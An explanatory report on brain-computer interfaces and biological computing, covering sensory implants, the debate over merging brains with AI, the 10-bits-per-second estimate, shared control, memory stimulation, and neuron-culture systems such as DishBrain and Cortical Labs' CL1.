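The most successful device for sending signals into the nervous system is the cochlear implant, which more than a million people have received. A processor behind the ear divides sound into frequency bands, and up to about 22 electrodes in the inner ear stimulate the matching parts of the auditory nerve. That is few compared with the nerve's roughly 30,000 fibres in a healthy ear, yet many users can hold a conversation by phone, although music usually sounds poor. The implant works well partly because the inner ear arranges pitch in order along its length, and partly because users' brains learn to interpret the new signals over several months.

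Deep brain stimulation treats Parkinson's disease and some other disorders. Surgeons place a thin lead with a few metal contacts deep in the brain, and a battery-powered device in the chest sends around 130 pulses a second through it. The pulses can greatly reduce tremor, probably by disrupting abnormal rhythms of brain activity, but they don't transmit detailed information.

Artificial touch requires more precision. In a 2021 experiment at the University of Pittsburgh, a paralysed man controlled a robotic arm through electrodes in his motor cortex. When the robot's fingers touched something, other electrodes stimulated the part of his cortex that normally receives signals from the hand. He took about 10 seconds to pick up and move an object with this feedback, compared with about 21 seconds without it.

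Restoring vision is harder still. PRIMA, an implant for people with advanced macular degeneration, is a 2-millimetre chip under the retina. Special glasses project a camera's image onto the chip's light-sensitive pixels. In a trial published in 2025, 26 of the 32 people who completed a year could read noticeably smaller letters than before. But the picture is very coarse, because the chip has only 378 pixels and the optic nerve has about a million fibres.

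People whose eyes or optic nerves no longer work would need an implant in the visual cortex. Stimulating a point there makes the person see a spot of light, and several spots together can form a simple shape. In 2021 researchers in Spain reported that a woman who had been blind for 16 years could recognise some letters using an implant with 96 electrodes. Adding more electrodes would not necessarily increase detail in proportion, because neighbouring spots can merge, and spots often shift when the eyes move.

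A few devices now both read from and write to the brain. Alexander reports in *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead* that a stroke patient controlled a computer with CorTec's implant, which was also stimulating his brain to help him recover movement.

### Why writing is coarser than reading

An electrode that records from one neuron can't stimulate only that neuron. Classic experiments found that the current $I$ needed to activate a cell grows with the square of its distance $r$ from the electrode, roughly as

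$$I \approx k r^2$$

where $k$ is typically about 1,300 microamps per square millimetre. A pulse of 100 microamps, at the upper end of what researchers use for artificial touch, therefore reaches about 0.28 millimetres. A sphere of that size in the human cortex holds roughly 2,000 neurons. The pulse activates only some of them, but it also triggers cells much further away whose fibres happen to pass through. It can't separate neurons that excite others from neurons that inhibit them, and it makes many cells fire together in a way they never normally would.

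Weaker pulses reach fewer cells but may be too faint for the person to feel. Optogenetics can target particular types of neuron with light, but it requires gene therapy, and most human trials so far have involved the eye.

Reading is also an easier problem for AI than writing. A speech decoder doesn't need to record most of the neurons involved, because a few hundred contain enough information about the intended movement. It can also learn from thousands of examples with known answers. When researchers write to the brain, they don't know which pattern of activity would produce a particular sight or feeling. They have to try one, ask the person what it was like, and try again. Card and colleagues collected 213 sentences of training data in half an hour, but nobody could describe artificial sensations in detail at that rate.

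### What limits the hardware

The brain reacts to electrodes as foreign objects. Scar tissue can build up around them and push neurons out of range. Stiff electrodes do extra damage because the brain moves slightly with every heartbeat. Flexible electrode threads should cause less scarring, but they can slip. Many of the threads in Noland Arbaugh, the first person to receive a Neuralink implant, pulled out of his brain within weeks of his operation in 2024, and engineers had to rewrite the software to restore his control of a computer cursor.

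In Card's participant, more than 90% of the electrodes in each array could still detect spikes after 19 months. But signals from even healthy electrodes drift from day to day, or within a single day, as the tissue shifts and the user gets tired. When Willett's team tested their decoder on sentences recorded closer in time to its training data, word errors fell from 17.4% to 11.8%, so drift had caused about a third of the errors. The home system deals with drift by retraining in the background on about two-thirds of the new sentences. It tests the changes on the rest and keeps only those that help.

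Wireless implants also have to limit how much data they send. If each of Card's measurements takes 16 bits, the raw signal from 256 electrodes amounts to

$$256 \times 30{,}000 \times 16 \approx 123 \text{ million bits per second}$$

Low-energy Bluetooth can carry at most about 2 million bits per second. An implant that sends only 512 numbers summarizing the raw signal every 20 milliseconds would need about 0.4 million, which fits easily. But the implant then has to do the processing itself, which produces heat. Engineers usually try to keep the surrounding tissue from warming by more than about 1°C, so they can't simply use a faster chip. Discarding the raw signal also loses details that a future decoder might have used.

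More electrodes would make decoding more accurate. In Willett's data, doubling the number of electrodes cut the word error rate by 43%. At that rate, going from 128 electrodes to 256 should have lowered the error rate from 23.8% to about 13.6%. Card's team reached 2.5% with 256, so better decoding, more training data and differences between the two participants probably mattered more than the extra electrodes.

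A few hundred well-placed electrodes may therefore be nearly enough for speech, but they are far too few to read the whole brain. If each of 256 electrodes picks up four neurons, the implant records about one neuron in every 84 million. A million electrodes of the same kind would produce 480 billion bits of raw data a second and still miss more than 99.99% of the brain's neurons.

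## Would connecting a person's brain to AI make either more capable?

For a healthy person, a direct connection to AI would probably add little to what a screen, a keyboard and a microphone already provide. People take in information quickly through their eyes and ears, and are limited mostly by how fast they can think and decide. Combining AI with a brain-computer interface has helped paralysed people considerably, and electrical stimulation has modestly improved some patients' memories. But nobody has shown that a healthy person with an interface does better intellectual work than the same person using AI on an ordinary computer.

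### The case for merging

Elon Musk argues that people will need to merge with AI to keep up with it. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, quote him describing Neuralink's long-term purpose as a fast connection to the brain "such that we can be symbiotic with AI". He thinks people have "a bandwidth problem" because their fingers are too slow. According to Stanford's *Brain implants could be the next computer mouse*, Neuralink's first goal was the more modest one of helping people with paralysis write, browse the web and play games.

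The paper *Brain Computer Symbiosis* compares a person and a computer to a factory, where the slowest step limits the output. Speaking, reading and moving a mouse carry between 1 and 50 bits a second, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. If this communication is the slowest step, speeding it up should make the person and computer more capable together.

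Merge Labs, which launched in January 2026, wants to widen the connection between brains and computers without putting electrodes into brain tissue. According to OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), the startup's mission is to bridge biological and artificial intelligence "to maximize human ability, agency, and experience". AI would interpret weak, noisy signals and adapt to each user. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, co-founded Merge Labs in a personal capacity, and OpenAI is one of its investors. Merge Labs has raised $252 million but is still in early research, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman raises $252 million for brain computer interface venture*.

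Other start-ups are trying ultrasound. Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) looks forward to a "telepathic future" and points out that 1,000 electrodes cover at most 0.001% of the brain. Aleph has made a very detailed image of the blood vessels in a living person's brain through the intact skull, but the image does not show thoughts. Gestala, a Chinese company, plans to treat chronic pain first and sell consumer electronics later, Qian Tongxin (2026) reports in the business outlet Yicai.

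### Bostrom's objections

In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom accepted that implants could help patients but thought them unlikely to produce superintelligence. Brain surgery can cause bleeding and infection, and a healthy person can get most of the same benefits from a computer outside the head.

Bostrom's main objection is that people already receive data faster than they can use it. The eye sends the brain nearly 10 million bits a second, and a large part of the cortex is specialised for interpreting them. Sending in more data would not make anyone think faster unless the parts of the brain that interpret it also improved. Since those parts make up most of the brain, he concluded that upgrading them would amount to building an AGI.

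Comparing species gives the objection some support. Serruya notes in *Bandwidth Is Not the Bottleneck* that bonobos and humans have much the same capacity to take in and send out information, so the difference in intelligence must come from what happens between input and output.

Bostrom also argued that each person's brain develops its own way of representing ideas, so nobody could simply copy knowledge from one brain to another. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) describes a study that found 5 to 13 measurably different meanings of even common nouns such as "penguin" among 100 people. But it also cites evidence that speakers of English, Chinese and French have partly matching brain activity when they hear the same story. An AI model might therefore learn to translate roughly between brains, though it would probably need training data from each one.

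Experiments that link brains are still far from letting people share thoughts. In 2019 researchers at the University of Washington linked groups of three people to play a game similar to Tetris. Two could see the whole screen and decided whether to rotate a falling block. A computer read their decisions from scalp recordings and sent them to the third person by applying magnetic pulses to the visual cortex, so that person saw either a flash or no flash. The five groups made the right choice 81% of the time on average. Each message was a single bit, and the players could have sent it faster by saying "yes" or "no".

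Skills would be even harder to transfer than facts. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, uses the example of a pianist, whose brain activity suits one pair of hands. Someone else's muscles, sense of touch and habits of correcting mistakes would differ, so stimulating that person's brain might speed up practice but could not replace it.

### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister estimate that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits a second. To get this figure, they consider how many different things a person could do in a given time, ignoring differences that don't affect the task, such as how hard a typist hits a key. If the possible actions have probabilities $p_i$, each choice carries on average

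$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i \ \text{ bits}$$

An expert typist copies about 120 words a minute, or two a second. A keyboard has dozens of keys, but English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit:

$$2\ \frac{\text{words}}{\text{s}} \times 5\ \frac{\text{characters}}{\text{word}} \times 1\ \frac{\text{bit}}{\text{character}} = 10\ \frac{\text{bits}}{\text{s}}$$

Meister told The Transmitter that this is like choosing between about 1,000 possible strings of letters every second.

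Slow fingers don't seem to be the cause. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it from memory. The cube has $4.3 \times 10^{19}$ arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. A record-holder studied his cube for 5.5 seconds, so he took in 11.8 bits a second with very little movement. Zheng and Meister therefore predict that Musk would communicate through an implant at about 10 bits a second, and that a telephone would serve him just as well.

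The figure is approximate. Zheng and Meister's table ranges from about 5 bits a second for memorising binary digits to 30–50 for recognising objects. For speech, they list 39 in one place and calculate 13 in another. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific* (2025) helps explain the gap, since the higher figure comes from counting sounds and the lower one from counting words.

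A more serious criticism is that the estimate leaves out most of what the nervous system does. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told Zimmer (2024), in The New York Times, that including the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give a vastly higher rate. He later co-wrote a published reply, *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*. Angle, in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, puts body posture alone at about 465 bits a second. Angle founded Paradromics, which makes high-bandwidth implants, so he has a stake in the answer. The criticism is still reasonable, and it matters for anyone trying to restore natural movement.

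It does little to support the merger argument, because the signals that keep someone upright would not help them reason with an AI. Sauerbrei himself found the case for a low rate in conscious tasks "pretty airtight".

Jiang cautions that all the measurements come from people using their natural bodies, so they can't rule out a faster stream of thought that is never expressed in behaviour. Jiang adds that brain signals are noisy, so an implant may need to record an enormous amount of raw data to recover even a slow message reliably. Adding electrodes to a speech implant may therefore still help, though the 10-bit estimate gives good reason to doubt that they would make the speaker think faster.

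### How much time could a faster link save?

Using Zheng and Meister's 5 bits per word, one can compare the best home speech implant with ordinary ways of communicating.

| Method | Words a minute | Bits a second |
|---|---|---|
| Average typing | 51 | 4.3 |
| Speech implant at home | 56 | 4.7 |
| Expert typing | 120 | 10 |
| Speaking at a comfortable pace for listeners | 160 | 13 |

The implant is about as fast as an average typist, but only about half of its sentences are exactly right. A healthy person could produce text nearly three times faster by dictating to a phone.

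Future implants will probably be faster, but they can save only the time people now spend typing or speaking. Suppose someone takes 30 minutes to write a 500-word message. At 51 words a minute, the typing takes about 10 minutes. Dictating the message would cut that to 3 minutes, for a total of 23. An implant that transferred the words instantly would cut the total to 20 minutes, only 3 fewer than dictation. The implant might save less in practice, because people think while they type.

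An implant would also need to distinguish what its user means to send from the words and actions that the brain prepares but the person then rejects. Jiang argues that as implants read more of this activity, users will have to put more effort into choosing and confirming what goes out. Strasser argues in *Read-Only Brain Computer Interfaces (BCI) will have little use for real-time creative work* that most of the effort in art and writing goes into precise changes to a particular word or shape, which are hard to specify with a vague mental image.

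Communication from AI to people has more room for improvement than communication from people to AI. *Leverage Laws* (2026), a study of how people work with AI agents, puts the limit for instructions at about 20 bits a second, the rate of speech, which dictation software is already approaching. But an agent can choose how to present its results, and a good diagram, which needs only a screen, can convey far more per second than a paragraph.

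The number of bits also doesn't measure their value. A person can describe a programming task in 30 words, or about 150 bits, and an AI agent may then do a day's work. AI has already made people much more capable by doing more with each instruction, without communication getting any faster.

### Sharing control with AI

AI can make up for a weak brain signal by doing part of the task itself, which engineers call shared control. In a simple version, the computer blends two commands:

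$$u = (1-\alpha)\,u_{\text{brain}} + \alpha\,u_{\text{AI}}$$

Here $u_{\text{brain}}$ is the movement decoded from the user's brain, $u_{\text{AI}}$ is the movement the AI recommends, and $\alpha$ sets how much the AI contributes, from 0 (no help) to 1. At 1, the AI determines the whole movement and the user can at most choose the goal.

In 2025 Jonathan Kao's team at the University of California, Los Angeles, tested shared control with one paralysed man and three healthy people. The participants used brain signals recorded from the scalp to move a cursor to targets on a screen, with and without an AI "copilot" that inferred where they wanted to go. With the copilot, the paralysed man hit 3.9 times as many targets in the same time. He also used a robotic arm to move four blocks to new positions in about six and a half minutes, which he couldn't do at all without AI.

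An earlier experiment, published in 2016 by researchers in Pittsburgh, used electrodes in the brains of two people with paralysed arms and legs to let them control a robotic arm. The user steered the arm towards an object, and a vision system helped position the hand for the grasp. Both people moved objects more successfully with this help than without it. When one of them was told which of two nearby objects to pick up, that person lifted the correct one in 92% of attempts, so the system was still following the user's choice.

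These results are useful for people who have lost movement, but both experiments compared a brain-computer interface plus AI with the same interface alone. A healthy person with a mouse would have done better at the cursor task. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, people achieved about 5 to 6 bits a second with a mouse and 0.3 to 0.5 with a headband interface. Implants are much better than headbands, but to show that an implant makes a healthy person more capable, researchers would have to compare someone using an implant and AI with the same person using a mouse and the same AI.

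### Stimulating memory

Stimulating the brain is the most direct attempt so far to improve thinking. In 2018 a team led from the University of Pennsylvania tested 25 people with epilepsy, who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. The participants memorised lists of words. Software learned which patterns of brain activity usually came before a forgotten word, and stimulated the side of the temporal lobe when it detected one of those patterns. Participants recalled about 15% more words than on lists without stimulation, which means 11 or 12 words instead of 10.

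Where the brain is stimulated matters a lot. In a 2016 study of 49 patients, stimulating the hippocampus or the neighbouring entorhinal region made memory worse on average.

Researchers at Wake Forest and the University of Southern California have tried to imitate the brain's own signals instead. They modeled how activity in one part of a patient's hippocampus normally leads to activity in another, and used the model to choose the pattern of stimulation. In 2018 they reported that this stimulation improved memory by 35 to 37% in a small group of epilepsy patients. A follow-up with 14 people, published in 2024, had less consistent results. The researchers tested each person's memory for several categories of image, and stimulation made a clear difference in only 22% of the combinations of person and category. Improvements were nearly twice as common as declines.

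None of these studies shows that stimulation can raise a healthy memory above its normal level. Epilepsy often damages memory, so the patients had more to regain. The best evidence from healthy people comes from studies that applied weak currents through the scalp. In 2022 a Boston University team gave 60 people aged 65 to 88 real or sham stimulation for 20 minutes a day over four days. Those who received real stimulation remembered more words, and the benefit lasted at least a month. But memory usually declines with age, so the stimulation may have only restored what they had lost.

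### What would AI gain?

An AI system might gain quick feedback from a person's brain. When people notice a mistake, their brain activity changes within about half a second, before they have said or done anything. In 2018 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used this signal to supervise a robot that was choosing between targets for a drill. Scalp electrodes detected when the person noticed an error, and sensors on the forearm read a gesture that showed the robot where to go instead. The share of correct choices rose from 70% to more than 97%.

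The gesture was essential, because the brain signal showed only that something was wrong. It is also a noisy signal. If right and wrong actions are equally common and a detector is correct with probability $q$, each reading provides

$$1 + q\log_2 q + (1-q)\log_2(1-q) \ \text{ bits}$$

A brain reading that distinguishes "good" from "bad" with 80% accuracy provides 0.28 bits. Pressing a "good" or "bad" button provides a full bit, so it would take nearly four brain readings to match it. Brain signals might still be useful when someone is too busy to press anything, or for collecting millions of small reactions without effort, though a camera can pick up some of those reactions too. For training a language model, a short typed correction is more informative than a button press or a brain reading, because it can explain what was wrong.

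A person could also approve an AI's decisions as it worked. This might make the AI safer or better aligned with what the person wants, but a direct link to the person's brain would not remove the main difficulty, the time it takes to understand what the AI has done. Xie and Alanwar give an average reading speed of 238 words a minute. At that rate, reading 100,000 words of an AI's work takes seven hours, and an implant that sent the person's verdict instantly would save only a few seconds.

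Human judgement also adds less as AI improves. In 2005 two amateur chess players using three ordinary computers won a tournament against grandmasters who also had computers. The amateurs needed skill at deciding when to trust each program, but no implants. Chess programs have since become so strong that a person's advice rarely improves their moves. Where people still have better judgement, or where the goal depends on what they want, they can usually give an AI enough guidance in a few sentences.

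## Can living neurons be used as computers?

Living neurons can do simple computing tasks, but so far ordinary chips can do all of them better. Neurons in a dish have become slightly better at the video game Pong within minutes. Organoids have helped to identify voices and Braille letters, though ordinary software did much of the computing in those experiments. The cells use almost no energy, but the equipment that keeps them alive uses much more.

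### Getting signals in and out

Researchers grow the neurons from human stem cells or take them from mouse or rat embryos. Some grow in a flat layer on a multielectrode array, a chip covered with electrodes that can stimulate nearby cells and record their spikes. Others grow as organoids, which researchers place on an array. The neurons connect to one another without anyone designing the wiring.

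A computer sends information to the neurons in a code, such as which electrode delivers a pulse and how often. It reads the result by counting spikes in chosen places. The "reward" is also electrical stimulation, usually a regular pattern after a good response and a random one after a bad response. It counts as a reward only if it changes what the cells do next.

Two different things can improve in a system like this. Suppose that the culture turns a stimulus $s$ into a response $r$, and a decoder turns the response into an answer $y$:

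$$r = C_\theta(s), \qquad y = D_\phi(r)$$

$\theta$ stands for the state of the cells and their synapses, and $\phi$ for the decoder's adjustable values. If only $\phi$ changes, the computer has learned to interpret a fixed response, as in the reservoirs built from worm wiring. If the answers improve while the decoder stays fixed, the cells have changed. To show that the cells learned from feedback, researchers also need a comparison in which cells receive the same stimulation regardless of how well they do.

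The idea that cultures of neurons can learn is more than 20 years old. The review *Emerging brain organoids* describes an experiment in which Shahaf and Marom kept stimulating a culture of rat cortical neurons until it gave a chosen response, then stopped. The culture came to give that response sooner.

### DishBrain and the game of Pong

Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022), in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, described the best-known experiment, which they ran from Cortical Labs, a company in Melbourne. Their system, DishBrain, connected a flat culture to a simplified version of Pong, in which a player moves a paddle to hit a ball. Each chip held about 800,000 cells from mouse embryos or about a million human cells grown from stem cells. The game ran in a loop:

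1. Eight electrodes told the culture where the ball was. The choice of electrode gave its height, and a pulse rate of 4 to 40 per second gave its distance.
2. The computer compared activity in regions of the chip that the team had labelled "motor". More activity in some moved the paddle up, and more in the others moved it down.
3. After a hit, all the electrodes delivered the same regular pulses, 100 per second, for a tenth of a second.
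4. After a miss, the culture received random pulses for four seconds, and the ball restarted in a random direction.

The team based the feedback on the free energy principle, a theory by Karl Friston, who co-wrote the paper. According to the theory, a living system acts to make its input less surprising. If so, neurons should learn to hit the ball because missing it leads to unpredictable stimulation.

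The experiment had three main controls: chips with no cells, cultures that moved the paddle without receiving any information about the ball, and a simulated player driven by random noise. Across 399 sessions, only the neurons that received information about the ball had longer rallies in the last 15 minutes than in the first five, and by then they outperformed all three controls. Non-neuronal cells, tested separately, did not improve either.

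One can estimate the size of the improvement from the paper's test statistic $t$ and the number of sessions $n$:

$$d = \frac{t}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad d_{\text{human}} = \frac{10.44}{\sqrt{138}} \approx 0.9, \qquad d_{\text{mouse}} = \frac{6.15}{\sqrt{101}} \approx 0.6$$

The average gain for human cells was about 0.9 times the standard deviation of the gains across sessions. A gain of that size is easy to detect, but it doesn't mean the cells played well. *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* (Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues, 2025), a later analysis of DishBrain data, gives an average of 69 rallies per 20-minute session, or one every 17 seconds. Up to eight of those seconds were random stimulation and a pause after the miss, so the ball typically stayed in play for only about nine seconds. Human cultures also began worse than the cell-free chips,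 and even at the end they did not have significantly more rallies of over three hits. The sessions came from just 11 human and nine mouse cultures, which makes the evidence weaker than the number of sessions suggests.

A second experiment, with 486 sessions, varied the feedback. Cultures improved over time when a miss led to random pulses, but not significantly when it led to silence or when the ball bounced and play continued. This is good evidence that feedback matters, but the three groups also received different amounts and patterns of stimulation, so some of the improvement might have come from the pulses making the network more or less excitable. Kagan and colleagues acknowledge the difference in stimulation and recommend testing stimulation that is unconnected to the game.

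The cells' memory was also poor, which would limit their usefulness as computers. Cultures seemed to start over in each session, and the team found no robust improvement over several days.

### The dispute over sentience

The paper's title says that the neurons "exhibit sentience", which Kagan and colleagues defined as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. Most readers take sentience to mean the ability to feel. A culture that changes its activity after stimulation arguably meets the paper's definition, whether or not it feels anything.

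Thirty neuroscientists objected in *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023), a letter that describes a "widespread negative reaction from the scientific community". Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023) replied in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience*. They denied trying to create media buzz, said their technical use of "sentience" was meant to be deflationary, and proposed that papers in the field include glossaries.

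The critics have the better case about the title. People who see only the headline won't read the technical definition in the text, and "adapt to feedback" would have described the result without suggesting feelings. An expert comment published by the Science Media Centre (2022) called the results "simple (albeit interesting and scientifically important) circuit responses", which seems about right.

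### Brainoware and trained decoders

Brainoware, which Feng Guo's team at Indiana University published in 2023, relied much more on a decoder. The review *Engineering brain organoids for functional validation and translational applications* explains that the system sends electrical signals into a human brain organoid and uses a computational "readout layer" to interpret the response. The organoid serves as the reservoir, and the software learns what each pattern of activity means.

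In the main test, the team converted 240 recordings of eight Japanese speakers saying vowels into patterns of pulses, and the system had to identify the speaker. Its accuracy rose from about 51% to 78% over two days of training, compared with 12.5% for guessing. The improvement disappeared when the researchers added a drug that blocks plasticity, so the cells contributed to it. But the organoid received no feedback on whether an answer was right. Repeated stimulation apparently changed it so that its responses were easier to tell apart, while the decoder learned to match those responses to speakers.

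Other groups have used the same approach for different inputs. *From Neural Activity to Computation* (2025) uses a culture as a reservoir for recognising digits and a decoder to interpret its responses. *Encoding tactile stimuli for Braille recognition with organoids* converts readings from a touch sensor into pulses. The decoder identified about 61% of Braille letters with one organoid and 83% with three combined. These are reasonable demonstrations of signal processing, but an ordinary program could classify the original sensor readings without any cells. To show that the organoid helps, researchers have to compare the full system with the same decoder on the raw input.

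*Evaluating Encoding Strategies for Closed-Loop Classification in Biological Neural Networks* (July 2026) has a more useful design. It first fits a decoder to a culture's responses to images of digits. It then turns on feedback, with pulses 100 times a second after a correct answer and five times a second after a wrong one. If the decoder stays fixed and the culture doesn't drift for reasons unrelated to the feedback, any improvement in the second phase would have to come from the cells.

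### From one dish to a server rack

Cortical Labs now sells a self-contained system, the CL1, for $35,000, according to TechSpot's *This $35,000 computer made of living human neurons can run Doom* (2026). Customers can also rent access over the internet. In August 2026 a rack of 20 units began running at the National University of Singapore's medical school, and Nexithon Technologies' *The Biological Data Center* (2026) reports that Melbourne already had 120 units. The Singapore rack contains about 4 million neurons according to Nexithon, or about 200,000 per unit, but 16 million according to IO+'s *World's first data center rack with living neurons unveiled* (2026).

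FinalSpark, a Swiss company, rents out organoids. The review *Advanced Brain‐on‐a‐Chip for Wetware Computing* says the company's Neuroplatform gives researchers anywhere round-the-clock access to 16 of them. Shared platforms like this could help the field by letting different teams run the same experiment without building their own cell laboratories.

The tasks have become more ambitious too. CL1 neurons have been part of a system that plays Doom, and in October 2026 *Scientists Have Built a Robot Dog Powered by Human Brain Cells* (Nield, 2026) described a robot controlled through Cortical Labs' neurons. The same month, the company announced HIVE, which links 15 CL1 units. *Living computers forge a 'hive mind' and work together to outsmart AI* (Thompson, 2026) reports that the linked units shared tasks and completed them more accurately. These company demonstrations have the same weakness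 as Eon's virtual fly, because the software may contribute more to the behaviour than the cells do. The obvious test is to replace the cells' responses with random spikes and measure how much worse the system performs.

The best evidence from outside the company comes from the University of California, Santa Cruz, where Ash Robbins and colleagues reported in 2026 that mouse organoids could learn to balance a virtual pole on a moving cart, a standard problem in control engineering. After a poor performance, a computer program chose which neurons to stimulate based on what had helped before. When it chose this way, the organoids performed well in about 46% of training cycles, compared with under 5% when it chose at random.

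The random control makes this result more convincing than DishBrain's, because both groups received stimulation and only its pattern differed. But the program was learning how to train the organoid, so the organoid did not solve the problem alone. The organoid also lost its improvement after less than an hour's rest. The study supports the claim that neurons in a dish can learn from feedback, but its task, cells and kind of feedback differed from DishBrain's. No independent group has yet repeated the Pong experiment. The 2025 analysis by Khajehnejad and colleagues is not independent, since four of its six authors had worked on DishBrain and it used data from the same system.

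### Does it learn from fewer examples?

Thomas Hartung's team coined the term "organoid intelligence" for a research programme that aims to compute with brain organoids, as *Opportunities and Challenges of Brain-on-a-Chip Interfaces* explains. The programme's supporters hope for computers that never stop learning, make decisions quickly and use little energy. The workshop report *First Organoid Intelligence (OI) workshop to form an OI community* starts from the fact that a human brain does all this on 20 watts. Cortical Labs says that its systems already need "minimal energy and training data to master complex tasks".

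Khajehnejad and colleagues tested the claim about training data by comparing DishBrain with three standard reinforcement learning algorithms. They gave each algorithm 70 practice rallies, about as many as a culture played in one session. The cultures did better than the algorithms on several measures.

That result is interesting but narrow. These algorithms start with random connections and are known for needing a lot of practice. A computer can also simulate many thousands of rallies in the 20 minutes a culture takes to play 70, so needing fewer rallies has no practical value for Pong. It would matter for a robot that could practise only in the real world, where each attempt takes time and may break something. Even then, the fair comparison is with methods designed to learn quickly, or with a model already trained on other tasks.

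### Counting the incubator

The claim about energy usually compares a brain with a data centre. For a working machine, the total power is

$$P_{\text{total}} = P_{\text{cells}} + P_{\text{heating}} + P_{\text{pumps}} + P_{\text{electronics}}$$

If neurons in a dish use as much power as neurons in a brain, 200,000 of them need

$$200{,}000 \times \frac{20 \text{ watts}}{86 \text{ billion}} \approx 47 \text{ microwatts}$$

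But the cells also need warmth, nutrients, clean gas, and a computer to stimulate and record them. Cortical Labs says a full rack of 30 units uses 850 to 1,000 watts, or roughly 30 watts per unit. At that rate, the equipment uses more than 600,000 times as much power as the cells. Nexithon Technologies notes that the company's energy claim has no published benchmark, so 30 watts is only a rough guide. Even at a tenth of that, the equipment would use more than 60,000 times as much power as the cells.

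A 30-watt CL1 uses about 65 times as much power per neuron as Hala Point, Intel's system of brain-like silicon chips, although Hala Point's artificial neurons are much simpler. The 30 watts don't include the energy needed to make the nutrients and grow the cells. In DishBrain, most human cultures took more than two months to grow.

The best argument that biological computers could eventually save energy is that larger cultures would spread the energy used for heating and pumping over more neurons. But to match the brain's power use per neuron, a 30-watt unit would have to support about 130 billion neurons, and those neurons would also have to do useful work. The right measure is energy used per correct answer, and no published result shows neurons using less energy than silicon by that measure.

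### Human brain tissue in mice

Organoids in a dish stop developing partly because they have no blood supply and no senses. In September 2026, a Stanford team led by Sergiu Pașca published a way to provide both. They deleted a gene in mouse embryos so that the animals grew almost no cerebral cortex or hippocampus, then placed four human organoids in the space this left in each newborn mouse.

Earlier transplants had stayed small because human neurons mature about 20 times more slowly than mouse neurons. By the time the human cells were ready to connect, the mouse neurons had already made most of the available connections. With little competition from mouse neurons, the new transplants grew from about 400,000 neurons to roughly 4 million, according to Cottier's *Transplanted human ‘mini brains’ mesh with mouse minds*. Blood vessels grew into the tissue, and its fibres reached as far as the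 spinal cord. EconoTimes' *Human Grafts Made Up 91.9% of Engineered Mice’s Cortical Tissue* reports that, after three months, the human tissue made up 91.9% of the cortex by volume in seven mice. But the human tissue had less than a third as many neurons as the roughly 14 million the mice had lost.

The transplants formed circuits with coordinated activity, and some contained a type of neuron that nobody had seen in organoids in a dish. Mice with transplants also did better on memory tests than mice with the space left empty, but the experiment doesn't establish that the human neurons did the remembering. Simon Schäfer, an organoid researcher quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on human derived brain organoids in mice*, said the study documented integration well at the level of cells and anatomy, "but not functionally". The tissue might have helped the mouse's own neurons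 in some other way. Switching off the human cells during a memory test would be a good way to check.

The transplant also lacked the cortex's normal layers. Pașca told NPR that the cells "don't know where up and down really is" (*Mice with human brain cells offer a tool to study disease*, 2026). So a living body helps human neurons mature and connect, but it doesn't make them form a proper cortex. The team wanted to study conditions such as epilepsy and cerebral palsy, and did not try to use the mice for computing.

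Stanford set up an outside ethics committee of ethicists, lawyers, patient advocates and neuroscientists, and Pașca presented to it regularly. The researchers stopped the experiments when the human cells were about six months old, before a connection could form that some scientists consider a hallmark of consciousness. Nita Farahany, a law professor who served on the committee without pay, agreed with stopping there but asked whether an animal on its way to consciousness might already have different interests. Anyone building a more capable computer from human neurons would face the same problem, because larger, more mature tissue with richer senses would probably compute better and be more likely to feel something.

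### Neurons compared with digital AI

| System | Neurons | How long it lasts | What it has done |
|---|---|---|---|
| CL1 | About 200,000 | Up to six months | Controlled games and a robot, with software |
| FinalSpark organoid | About 10,000 | Up to about 100 days | Given researchers remote access to living neurons |
| Stanford transplant | About 4 million | Researchers stopped at six months | Formed active circuits in a mouse |
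| Digital AI model | None | Indefinitely, with backups | Programming, mathematics and much other professional work |

Matching the number of neurons in one human brain would take 430,000 CL1 units, costing about $15 billion. The units still would not be a brain, because each has a flat, randomly connected culture and only a few channels to the outside.

The bigger practical problem is that nobody can copy what a culture has learned, so it is lost when the cells die. A company can train an AI model once and run a million identical copies. Each culture grows differently, so researchers have to test it and often fit a new decoder to it. In DishBrain, cultures whose activity was too uneven across the chip never did better than the controls. Activity also changes over time in the same culture, a problem that *Dynamic sampling of non-stationary spontaneous activity in dissociated neuronal networks*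 (2026) addresses.

No experiment with living neurons has yet made AI more capable. In 2022, Kagan and colleagues suggested that a general form of biological intelligence might, in theory, arrive before AGI because biology is so efficient. Since then, digital AI has gone from chatbots to agents that can do a day's programming, while the best-controlled experiments with neurons still involve balancing a pole or hitting a ball. The research is already useful for testing drugs and studying how neurons learn. It would start to matter for AI if a culture learned a practical task from less experience than the best software needs and remembered it for weeks, and if another laboratory reproduced the result.
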